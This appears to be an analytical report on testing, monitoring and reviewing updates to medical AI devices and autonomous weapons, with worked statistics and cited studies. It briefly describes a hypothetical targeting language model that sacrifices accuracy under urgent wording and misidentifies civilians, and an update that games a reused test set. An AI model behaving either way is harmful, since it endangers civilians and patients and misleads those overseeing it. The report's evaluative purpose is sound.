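n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the standard, 0.85, and p₁ is the good program's true sensitivity, 0.90. For a 2.5% chance of passing a program that only just reaches 85%, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means the good program would still fail one time in five, z₂ is 0.84. The test then needs about 363 images.

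If only 5% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the company has to collect about 7,300 images to find 363 cases. It can save work by searching hospital archives for known cases, as long as it doesn't pick mostly the obvious ones. It also needs enough cases in each subgroup where it wants the same level of proof.

The number of cases needed rises quickly as the pass mark approaches the program's true performance. Proving a sensitivity above 87.5% instead of 85% would take about 1,300 cases. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will determine the sample size and what clinical considerations they used to set their pass marks, but its guidance doesn't give figures for sample sizes or pass marks.

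### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority test limits the loss from one update. If each version may be 2 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates can take sensitivity from 90% to 70% without breaking the rule. Larger tests don't prevent this. An update that loses exactly 2 points will rarely pass, but one that loses 1 point is more likely to pass a larger test, because a more precise estimate makes it easier to show that the loss is within the margin.

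Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine treatment, describes how it happens. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another shows the same for drug C compared with drug B, but nobody checks how much of drug A's original benefit is left. The article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's own placebo trials.

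Something similar has happened with predicates in the FDA's 510(k) process. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test for the origin of tumors, cleared in 2008, to software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and then to a 1995 system that screened for illegal drugs. All three used a computer program to compare samples with a database.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated bio-creep in medical AI. A simulated manufacturer kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and six policies determined which to approve. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies) improved and neither fell by more than 5 points.

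In one simulation, the proposals slowly got worse. Each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered.

| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly worsened | Final sensitivity when proposals rose and fell |
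|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with a larger budget after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the latest version let through about nine harmful updates and lowered sensitivity by 7 points. Comparing only with the original worked well in that simulation but badly in the second, because an update could undo most of the earlier improvements and still look acceptable next to the original.

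The error budget caps the expected number of bad approvals over a period, here at 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test falls outside the period. The two budget policies did well in both simulations.

The budget policies were slower to approve good updates, however. When the manufacturer retrained its program on a growing set of data, almost all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 92% for the policy of approving every update and about 83% for the budget policies, so some patients would have waited longer for a better program.

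The budgets also failed when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. In that case, the basic budget policy ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposed letting the program decline to answer when it has become unreliable. The X-ray program would then leave the image in the normal queue. This limits the average harm if conditions change gradually and the company can find out the right answer for every patient it monitors. Many hospitals couldn't meet the second condition.

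Feng and colleagues concluded that their two budget policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They raised the possibility of human experts doing a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. The tank weapon's change plan is similar, but its central lawyers return after 60 days or four updates.

### Which version to compare with

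Suppose the X-ray company has improved its program's sensitivity from 90% to 96% and then starts to release worse versions. With a 2-point margin, and leaving chance aside, the possible loss depends on the comparator:

| Comparator | Lowest sensitivity allowed | How quickly the program could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | No limit | 2 points lost with each update |
| Cleared version | 88% | One update |
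| Both | 88% | Four updates |
| Every earlier approved version | 94% | One update |

Comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, as the FDA recommends, prevents a sudden fall from 96% to 88% but not a gradual one. Comparing it with every approved version protects earlier improvements, but the company has to keep all those versions working, and each extra comparison makes a good update more likely to fail by chance. Comparing it with the original, the latest and the best version so far would give nearly the same protection with less work.

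Drift can also make the old versions poor comparators. If new scanners reduced the cleared version's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, an update with 79% sensitivity would look acceptable next to it. That update would fail a fixed minimum of 85%, so the company needs a fixed standard as well.

### Harmful updates that pass by luck

Even with a strict comparator, a harmful update can pass by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company wanted at most a 2.5% chance of ever passing a harmful update in a series of ten, it could divide that 2.5% among the updates, allowing 0.25% for each. The test against the 85% standard would then need about 630 cases instead of 363.

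Equal shares work only if the company knows in advance how many updates it will make. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses shares that shrink quickly enough to add up to a fixed total, however long the series. Apart from a small reserve, update r gets 6/(π²r²) of the permitted error. The first update gets 61%, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%.

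They tried this on two AI agents that analyze experiments, such as studies of whether a new version of a drug delivers the same dose as the original. A language model proposed ten updates to each agent. The agents were supposed to make a false claim at most 5% of the time. Without the checks, the rate of false claims reached 9.8% for one agent and 18.3% for the other. With the checks, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best choice of safe updates would have given.

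The method depends on simulated data, which are cheap to produce and have known answers. The X-ray company has to pay radiologists to label every new image, so it will be tempted to reuse the old ones.

### Using the same test images again

Reusing a test set inflates scores even if the engineers never see the images. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four FDA scientists, simulated a developer who tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022). The original model was already the best possible, so every update was worse. The developer learned only whether each update had passed, and whenever one did, kept changing the model in the same direction. At least one inferior update passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the test results indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

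Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example in which a new version copies a good model's answers on every stored case and gets every other case wrong. This version would pass the test every time but be useless in a hospital.

Telling the engineers only whether each update passed or failed reduces what they can learn about the images, but the simulation shows that this isn't enough by itself. The company also has to divide the permitted error among all the proposals that could have been tested, because each result influences the next proposal. Ten tests can lead to 1,023 different proposals, and sharing the error equally among them would make the test so strict that few good updates passed.

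Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful methods. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests, and the calculation accounts for the similarity usually found between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 cases and mostly good updates, an average of two updates passed under equal sharing and 5.5 under the best new method. The final models had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The best method requires the developer to specify in advance how it would normally produce updates, which a company with a change plan has largely done already.

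Choosing the best of many candidates on the test images causes a similar problem. Sunaryono tested a remedy that needs no new labels, which is to choose an update on one part of the existing data and judge it on another. On 12 clinical tasks, the share of accepted updates that brought no real improvement fell from 20% to zero, although the tasks came from only six sources. The method applies to one update at a time, so a company would still have to control the error over a series.

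The company could also replace some of the images after each update, which would keep the test current as hospitals change their machines. An outside organization could hold the images and report only whether an update passed. This would cost more, but it would reduce the company's control over its own test.

### Choosing a legal standard for a weapon

The law of war sets no error rate, so a weapons reviewer has to start from phrases written for people, such as "reasonable belief" or "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful. One handbook on rules of engagement instead requires soldiers to identify a target by sight or by certain technical means. This rule is easier to check, but a poor sensor could meet it.

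A machine has no beliefs, so "reasonable belief" can only sensibly refer to what the commander believes about the targets the weapon will select. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on where the weapon is used as well as its error rate. Suppose the weapon recognizes 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. Among 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it would select 90 tanks and one truck, so the commander could be fairly confident that any one target was a tank. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it would select nine tanks and ten trucks. The commander could not reasonably believe that any one of those targets was probably a tank, even though the software and its test results are the same. "Reasonable certainty" seems to require more confidence than "reasonable belief", but nobody has established how much more.

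Some weapons lawyers propose that a machine should do at least as well as a trained human operator, and better where possible. Testers could check this with a non-inferiority test. Suppose soldiers and the weapon each mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the army would accept an error rate for the weapon up to 1 percentage point higher than the soldiers'. Showing that the weapon is within that margin would take about 3,100 civilian vehicles, each shown to both the soldiers and the weapon, if the two make their mistakes independently. The army would also have to decide whether to test rested soldiers at a desk or tired ones in the field, which could change the result considerably.

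A pass mark that only requires the weapon to judge targets as well as soldiers do may be too low. One soldier's misjudgment usually affects one attack, but every weapon with the same software may make the same mistake about the same kind of vehicle. A soldier who is unsure can also wait for a better view, which the weapon may not be able to do.

Another proposal bases the threshold on how much a failure would harm the weapon's ability to comply with the law. Overlooking a tank has no legal consequence, so the army could set that threshold for military reasons alone. Mistaking an ambulance for a tank could kill protected people, so that threshold should be very strict. The army can estimate the harm from the number of civilian vehicles it expects the weapon to encounter. If the weapon encounters 50 a day, a 1% error rate means it wrongly selects one every two days on average.

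The threshold based on harm seems the best starting point, because it ties the pass mark to what happens to civilians. The comparison with soldiers is still useful as a minimum, since a weapon that made more mistakes than the people it replaced would be hard to justify. Under either standard, someone still has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable. That isn't a technical decision, although engineers can calculate the consequences of each answer.

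### What a weapon test can prove

The number of trials an army can run also limits which thresholds it can use. If a weapon has a true failure rate of 1%, its chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the weapon fails once, testers need about 470 trials in total to support the same 1% limit.

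The 5% chance applies to every update, because each retrained model needs its own test. The tank weapon's change plan allows up to four updates before the central lawyers return. If all four versions had a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass the 300-vehicle test would be about 18%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the army would have to test each version on roughly 440 loaded vehicles.

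These figures hold only for conditions like those in the test. If the army divides its 300 vehicles equally among ten combinations of weather, light and terrain, it has 30 for each. Thirty trials in heavy rain without a failure show only that the failure rate there is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below about 1% in every combination, the army would need 3,000 vehicles, and it would still know little about the failure rate in untested conditions such as snow.

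The army should set its pass mark for the worst conditions in which it plans to use the weapon, because an enemy who learns that the weapon works poorly in heavy rain will move its tanks when it rains. The army should also exclude from the operating limits any conditions it can't test well enough. In a hospital, an average over typical conditions is often a fair guide, because patients don't try to make the X-ray program fail.

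## Monitoring in service and withdrawing a bad update

When the army tests its retrained tank model on 300 loaded trucks, it has to guess what civilians will be driving. The X-ray company tests its program on images that reflect the machines and patients hospitals had when the images were collected. Trucks, machines and patients can change after the release, and an update can contain a fault that the tests missed. Monitoring can reveal these problems, but it helps only if somebody acts on the results.

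### What to monitor

For the X-ray program, the company and its hospitals can monitor:

- inputs, such as the type of X-ray machine, the patients' ages and the share of images that arrive late or incomplete
- outputs, such as the share of images the program flags
- outcomes, meaning whether each patient really had a collapsed lung
- use outside the operating limits, such as images of children or of adults on unlisted machines

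Inputs and outputs are available immediately, and no doctor has to label them. If the program normally flags 8% of images and one week flags 14%, something has changed, though it could be the patients rather than the program. The share can also stay at 8% while the program misses more collapsed lungs and raises more false alarms. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* similarly notes that indirect monitoring may miss changes that matter to patients, but the data needed to monitor outcomes directly may not be available.

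*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization, excluding any that engineers had retrained. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, while outcome records came later. Calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens, often worsened before the systems' ability to rank patients did. For example, if a program gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk and 35 of them fall ill, it is badly calibrated, even if it still gives sicker patients higher scores overall. All four systems belonged to one organization, so the warning signs could appear in a different order elsewhere.

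Outcomes are hard to get partly because doctors may confirm a diagnosis only after another scan or a follow-up visit. Acting on the software's advice can also change the outcome. If a program warns that a patient will become unstable and the staff treat the patient in time, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. The X-ray program's sensitivity can look better than it is, because a radiologist who trusts the program may look less carefully at images it didn't flag, and a small collapse that both overlook never enters the count of missed cases.

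Armies often don't investigate what they hit. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a research paper from the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, cites findings that the US military devotes too few resources to collecting data after attacks. Most of its assessments focus on whether the attack achieved its military objective, for example to decide whether to strike again. If a weapon mistakenly attacks five civilian trucks in separate strikes and investigators examine a random tenth of all strikes, there is a 59% chance that they examine none of the five.

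### How long a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed

Suppose a hospital takes 40 chest X-rays a day and 5% show a collapsed lung, or two cases a day. The program has been catching 90% of them. The hospital takes 30 days to confirm each case. The company checks the confirmed cases in batches of 100, and an alarm goes off if the program missed too many in a batch.

Each batch covers 50 days. If P is the chance that a batch sets off the alarm, and sensitivity falls on the first day of a batch, the average delay in days is:

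50 / P + 30

With the alarm set at 17 missed cases, P is 0.81 if sensitivity has fallen to 80% and 0.33 if it has fallen to 85%. The table compares this threshold with a lower one.

| Alarm threshold | Average delay if sensitivity falls to 80% | Average delay if it falls to 85% | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 missed cases in 100 | 92 days | 183 days | One every 6.6 years |
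| 14 missed cases in 100 | 82 days | 107 days | One every 13 months |

At the higher threshold, the program misses about 18 additional patients before the company notices a fall to 80%. The number is also about 18 for a fall to 85%, because the smaller fall takes twice as long to detect.

The lower threshold detects the smaller fall much sooner. But a company with 200 such hospitals would have to investigate about 180 false alarms a year, compared with 30 at the higher threshold, and its staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

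The company could also pool the cases from all 200 hospitals. If sensitivity fell everywhere, a batch would fill in six hours, and nearly all the remaining delay would come from confirming the diagnoses. But if it fell from 90% to 80% at only one hospital, the pooled figure would drop to 89.95%, and nobody would notice. So the company also needs to check each hospital separately.

### A risk score at the Veterans Health Administration

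The US Veterans Health Administration uses a program called Care Assessment Needs to estimate which patients will go to the hospital or die within 90 days. It scores more than five million veterans. The version that went into service in January 2019 is a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) based on records from 2016.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied this version's unchanged formula to records from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to the patients. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who went to the hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimated that the program wrongly flagged 18,288 more people than it would have at the earlier rate. They found no significant decline before the pandemic. Many of the inputs changed once it began, including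 office visits, telehealth use and hospital admissions.

Lower rates of hospitalization and death could explain nearly all of this decline, so the program had not necessarily become worse at ranking patients. Over the same period, the share of all veterans who went to the hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The program flagged about 48% of these veterans in both the first and the last year. If it still caught 48% and flagged the same number of patients overall, the lower rates alone would reduce the share of flagged patients who went to the hospital or died from 18.3% to about 14.4%.

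The decline still matters to the people using the scores. In the first year, a team with time to help 100 flagged veterans would have reached about 18 who would be hospitalized or die, but only 14 in the last year. Some Veterans Health Administration offices also use the high-risk group to track palliative care, so the extra false positives make that measure less reliable.

The performance of deployed programs doesn't always decline. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a program for managing blood cultures whose performance stayed within statistical control limits from October 2021 to September 2022. That period included 328 COVID-19 cases, although the program's training data had none. Since changes in the conditions where a program is used don't reliably predict a loss of performance, there is no good substitute for measuring it.

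### Incident reports and post-market plans

In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it must report within five working days. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too.

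These rules work better for a broken part than for a model that has drifted. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that tells a healthy patient there is an 80% chance of disease. The program may still be correct, since one in five patients given that figure should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 such patients have the disease, the program is clearly wrong. No single patient's case reveals this, so the error may go unreported.

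Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, which could mean that those devices were unsafe, that many people used them, or that their manufacturers were unusually diligent. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither description indicated that the device was responsible. None of the 943 reports recorded where the event took place, so the FDA couldn't use them to detect a program failing at one kind of hospital.

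The paper suggests that manufacturers report quarterly on performance and on changes to training data and conditions of use. That would help with slow drift, but after a bad update a hospital might need a warning within days.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, manufacturers must have a plan for collecting and analyzing data throughout a device's life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or unexpected serious deterioration in health within 10 days, and a serious public health threat within two days. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also update a safety report every year or two, depending on the risk class.

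The regulation also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This requirement is more useful for detecting drift, because 20 delayed diagnoses can count together even if none would be reportable by itself. Somebody still has to recognize that the X-ray program contributed to the delays.

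### What recalls show

In a software recall, the company usually corrects the software rather than having hospitals return it. Most recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls of 60 devices among 950 devices on the FDA's AI list. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls took place within a year of clearance, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended. The count left out software updates that companies hadn't labeled as recalls, so it would miss a poor model replaced in a routine release.

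In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used different data and counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization. They also found that 39 of the devices were the subject of 179 European field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective action. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them, which supports monitoring for use outside the operating limits.

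*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, which include lost scans and slow start-up as well as wrong answers. Manufacturers often don't disclose whether they have retrained a model, so it is hard to tell how many recalls resulted from a bad update. A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety if the company has no way to notice a decline in performance.

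### The FDA's questions about monitoring

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It also asked what leads them to investigate further and how they define and respond to a loss of performance. It was particularly interested in methods already used on a large scale. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

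The FDA hasn't turned the answers into requirements. Its August 2026 discussion paper, which covers only generative AI, lists possible methods, including periodically repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and monitoring for drift. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency also asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Covington links the paper to advisory committee meetings in 2024 and 2025 but doesn't describe it as a response to the earlier request.

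The most important of these questions is probably how to divide the work between the manufacturer and the hospitals. The manufacturer can compare hundreds of hospitals but doesn't see what happens to each patient. The hospital has the patients' records but may have no one who can analyze them. Hospitals could sensibly send confirmed cases to the manufacturer and leave the statistics to it, but someone would have to pay for the staff time and privacy agreements this requires.

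### Monitoring weapons in service

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify that an autonomous weapon has a monitoring regime before it is fielded. The regime must detect and address changes in the weapon's surroundings, in the data it receives and in how soldiers use it, if these could make a failure more likely. These categories resemble those for the X-ray program but don't include outcomes. The Pentagon's testing director separately sets standards for collecting data after fielding.

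The officials must also verify that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in use. For the tank weapon, this could mean a trial in which a workshop receives a report of an attack on a hay wagon, retrains and tests the model, and loads it onto every vehicle. The directive doesn't set a time limit. An army that can retrain a model overnight may still need a week to test it.

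If the senior review is waived for an urgent need, these checks are waived too. The armed service still has to monitor the weapon, but the weapon could be used in battle before anyone outside the service has confirmed that the monitoring works.

Monitoring can also show that a legal review relied on a mistake. Lawand's guide for the Red Cross advises states to reconsider a review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects. Kwik notes that Belgium's procedure requires this when relevant new information becomes available. This differs from a periodic review or one that follows a modification, because new information alone prompts it.

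### Iterative assessment

Kwik builds on this idea in a broader proposal called iterative assessment. In one of his hypothetical cases, an army uses drones for a month in a region where people wear traditional patterned clothing. From a certain angle, the pattern makes the drones mistake civilians for targets. The army had tested the drones on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons kill civilians, and each commander treats the deaths as an isolated accident.

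Neither the drones nor the region has changed, so most rules on modified weapons wouldn't require another review. But the army would know more if the platoons had compared reports. Kwik therefore treats every legal review as provisional, with the army collecting data from each deployment and the reviewers revising their conclusions when the data contradict them. Since this process could take longer than the month in his example, he wants commanders to share reports with each other and with their superiors, and to act before the lawyers finish.

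In the tank weapon example, a commander who hears that another unit's vehicle attacked a loaded farm truck should assume that their own vehicles could do the same, because they run the same model. If the weapon stored each image with its decision, engineers could reconstruct the mistake.

Kwik presents iterative assessment as best practice, not a binding legal duty, and acknowledges that tracking civilian harm after every attack could take surveillance aircraft and staff away from other work. On his account, a commander who keeps using a weapon after learning of a risk acts unreasonably, but it is hard to blame one who never learned of it. A commander worried about blame might therefore prefer not to investigate. Making data collection a duty in its own right, as the directive partly does, would reduce that temptation.

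### Deciding what to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of the problem, but the people responsible may have to act before they find it. Their main options are:

| Response | X-ray program | Tank weapon | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Stop using it for the affected machines or patients | Use it only where there are no civilians | The hospital or manufacturer; the commander |
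| Revert | Restore the previous version | Reload the base version | The manufacturer; the commander, through the workshop |
| Suspend | Radiologists read images in the normal order | Soldiers select every target themselves, with other weapons | The hospital, manufacturer or regulator; the commander |
| Review again | A new submission to the FDA or notified body | A new legal review | The regulator; the central lawyers |

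A new review usually takes too long to be the only response, so it should accompany one of the others. Suspension is the safest choice when nobody understands the fault and people can manage without the system. Suspending the X-ray program is fairly easy, since radiologists read every image anyway. It could be much harder for a hospital that had reduced its night staff because it relied on the program.

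A restriction should be at least as broad as the evidence suggests. In the drone example, Kwik would accept a commander's decision to stop using the drones, to use them only after surveillance had found no local civilians, or to keep them for defense in places without civilians. He would not accept merely checking that nobody was wearing distinctive clothing, because the reports showed only that the victims were local civilians, and the role of the clothing was a guess. The X-ray company could make the same mistake by blaming one hospital's new machine when the program was actually missing cases in older patients.

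Kwik is stricter about another hypothetical system, a language model that helps officers choose targets. When officers write urgently, the model puts speed ahead of accuracy and identifies civilians as targets. The army could tell officers to avoid words such as "faster", but the model might also react to anger or desperation. Kwik would take it out of service until the army had tested its reactions to emotional language much more thoroughly. Extensive testing is the better response here because a list of forbidden words only addresses behavior that somebody has already noticed.

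The people who can act fastest on a bad update often have reasons to delay. A manufacturer may not want to tell its customers about a fault, and a commander may need the weapon that day. The stop rule in the tank weapon's change plan helps because it requires a return to the base version after any confirmed attack on a civilian vehicle. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk medical AI apply, hospitals will have to suspend any such system they have reason to think presents a risk.

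A supplier that discovers a fault in an American military system can't correct it without the government's approval. An officer authorized to approve urgent corrections has to be available, or the ban on unapproved changes could keep a known fault in service.

### When the old version no longer works

Reverting looks like the safest response to a bad update, because the old version has a record. But that record describes its performance under earlier conditions. The cleared version of the X-ray program caught 91% of collapsed lungs on the old machines and 78% on the new ones. Suppose the company later releases an update that passes its tests, and hospitals buy more of the new machines until these produce 60% of the images. Monitoring then shows that the update catches only 85% of cases overall. The company could restore the cleared version, but that would catch about 83%:

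0.4 × 91% + 0.6 × 78% = 83.2%

Restoring it would make the average worse, though it might still be right for a hospital that had kept its old machines.

The tank weapon's base version would again overlook tanks covered in tires. It could also be more dangerous to civilians than before. If families had begun to flee in trucks with metal sheets over the windows, the base version might mistake those trucks for tanks, and its original tests wouldn't have included them. The army would have to suspend or restrict the weapon until it had tested the base version on such trucks.

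Sometimes there is no old version to restore. The formula in the veterans' risk score never changed, so undoing an update couldn't have helped. A program built on a supplier's general-purpose model may have the same problem if the supplier has withdrawn the earlier model. Restoring an old version may also reopen a security hole that the update had closed.

The company can prepare by running the previous version on current patients without showing its results to doctors. The FDA's discussion paper describes testing new devices in a similar way, which Arnold & Porter call "shadow deployment". When an alarm goes off, the company can compare both versions on the same recent cases before deciding which one to use.

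## Checking that the reviews were done

Suppose the X-ray company retrains its program, decides the update is too small to need a new 510(k), and puts a note in its files. The army retrains its tank sensors and decides the update is too small to need a legal review. Either decision could be wrong. An FDA inspector has a legal right to read the company's note, but the only people who can check the army's decision usually work for the army's own government.

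### How many states review their weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds more than 170 states. Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 known to carry out reviews, but that count comes from a 2019 piece in The Strategist, an Australian policy site. There doesn't seem to be a newer count.

The true number may be higher, because Article 36 doesn't require a permanent committee and a single defense official can carry out reviews without outsiders noticing. But even if three times as many states review weapons as researchers knew about in 2019, nearly two-thirds of the treaty's members would still not be reviewing them. A state on the list may also review a new missile carefully but not its later software updates.

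Membership in the protocol is a poor guide to which states review weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate says that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none. Buchan knows of two non-members that carry out reviews, Israel and the United States.

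The United States reviews weapons because Pentagon policy requires it, and it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Buchan considers the case that Article 36 does reflect customary law. States included a similar duty in the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and so many have joined the protocol containing Article 36 that their membership might itself be evidence of a general rule. But most members don't seem to follow the rule, and the non-members that review weapons don't call it a legal duty.

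Buchan finds a firmer basis in the Geneva Conventions, which require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. In his view, a state can't do this without checking a weapon before its forces use it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it covers only the law of war and doesn't apply while a weapon is still in development. If Buchan is right, the United States could break international law by fielding a new weapon without a review. Otherwise, the government can change its own requirements, as the White House did when it ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09.

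### Why the reviews stay secret

Article 36 requires a state to decide whether a weapon is lawful, but not to publish its decision. States usually cite national security and commercial confidentiality as reasons for keeping reviews secret. The December 2025 draft of CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily while "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information".

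Both reasons have some force. An enemy could exploit the tank weapon's test results, and the company that built the model wouldn't want competitors to read about the training data. But neither reason explains why a state can't disclose how its reviews work or how many modified weapons it reviewed last year.

Some states publish more about their reviews than others. A 1990 US Army memorandum that sets out the legal reasoning on open-tip ammunition for snipers in detail has been public for decades. Australia has published its guide to weapons reviews, and an online portal is devoted to legal reviews. Outsiders can learn from a guide what a state intends to do, but not whether its lawyers reviewed each retrained version of a particular weapon.

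Secrecy also makes waivers hard to track. The directive doesn't require a public announcement when the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives a senior review for an urgent military need. Congress is the outside body most likely to find out, because a defense law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to it periodically through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports may still reveal little about updates, since the Pentagon doesn't have to send small ones for senior review.

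### What inspectors and the public can see of a medical device

FDA inspectors can visit a manufacturer and read its records, including the notes that explain why an update didn't need a new 510(k). Since February 2026, when new quality rules took effect, they can also read internal audit reports, which the old rules generally let companies withhold. If the inspectors find a serious problem, the agency can send a warning letter, which it normally publishes.

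In 2023, the FDA sent such a letter to iRhythm, a maker of heart monitors, after a 2022 inspection. Among other things, the agency objected that the company was promoting its Zio AT monitor for high-risk patients who needed near-real-time monitoring, although the FDA had cleared it for patients who didn't. The FDA considered this a major change in intended use that required a new 510(k). Patients had been using the monitor in the meantime, but the FDA did find the problem, and its letter is public.

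A company that departs from its authorized change plan can face the same consequences. If it releases an update without filing a required new submission, the device is "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law. These terms apply to a device that lacks the authorization it needs, even if no one has tampered with it. The government can seek a court order to stop sales, have the devices seized or, in serious cases, prosecute.

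The plan also makes the inspector's job easier. The inspector can compare the test results with the pass marks the company promised to meet, instead of having to argue with the company about whether an update was "significant". If the X-ray program lost four points on the old machines and the plan allowed a loss of two, the update missed the pass mark.

Inspectors see only a sample of this work. In 2017, Congress replaced the fixed two-year inspection schedule for most devices with a risk-based one, and the FDA has since lost many of the people who support inspections. In the European Union, notified bodies must audit the manufacturers they certify at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. More frequent visits help, but an auditor who has two days at a company that releases monthly updates still has to choose which updates to review.

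The public sees much less than inspectors do. The FDA publishes its 510(k) decisions, usually with a summary of the evidence. It does not publish a list of the updates that companies have made under change plans or documented only in their own files. A hospital can therefore learn from the FDA that GE HealthCare may add certain models to its outlining software, but not which ones GE has added. The lack of public detail also limited Wu and colleagues' count of retrained devices.

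Companies could fill most of this gap by publishing a few lines about each release, giving its date, version number, changes and main test results. A company that follows its plan already has this information, so publishing it would take little extra work.

### Borrowing checks from other fields

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and the British group Article 36 have proposed applying lessons from other regulated fields to weapons reviews. Two from medicine would help with updates. An army could keep a complete log of its updates, including those it considered too small to review, and give an inspector from outside the program the right to read it.

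The inspector would only need to check a random sample of updates. Suppose an army issues 200 updates in a year, and ten of them should have had a legal review but didn't. An inspector who examines 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who examines 50 has about a 95% chance. An office that expects skipped reviews to be found has a good reason to send doubtful cases to the lawyers.

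This works only if the log is complete. The inspector could test that by taking a few weapons from different units, computing a hash of each model's weights and looking for the hashes in the log. A missing hash means somebody loaded a version without recording it. Neither check would show whether the legal reviews were good, so the inspector would also need someone who could evaluate them.

Researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security made a related suggestion at the Geneva talks, according to the United Nations transcript. They wanted states to keep records, such as operational logs, to reconstruct how an autonomous weapon had functioned. If a weapon attacked a bus, for example, the records would help investigators determine which version was running at the time.

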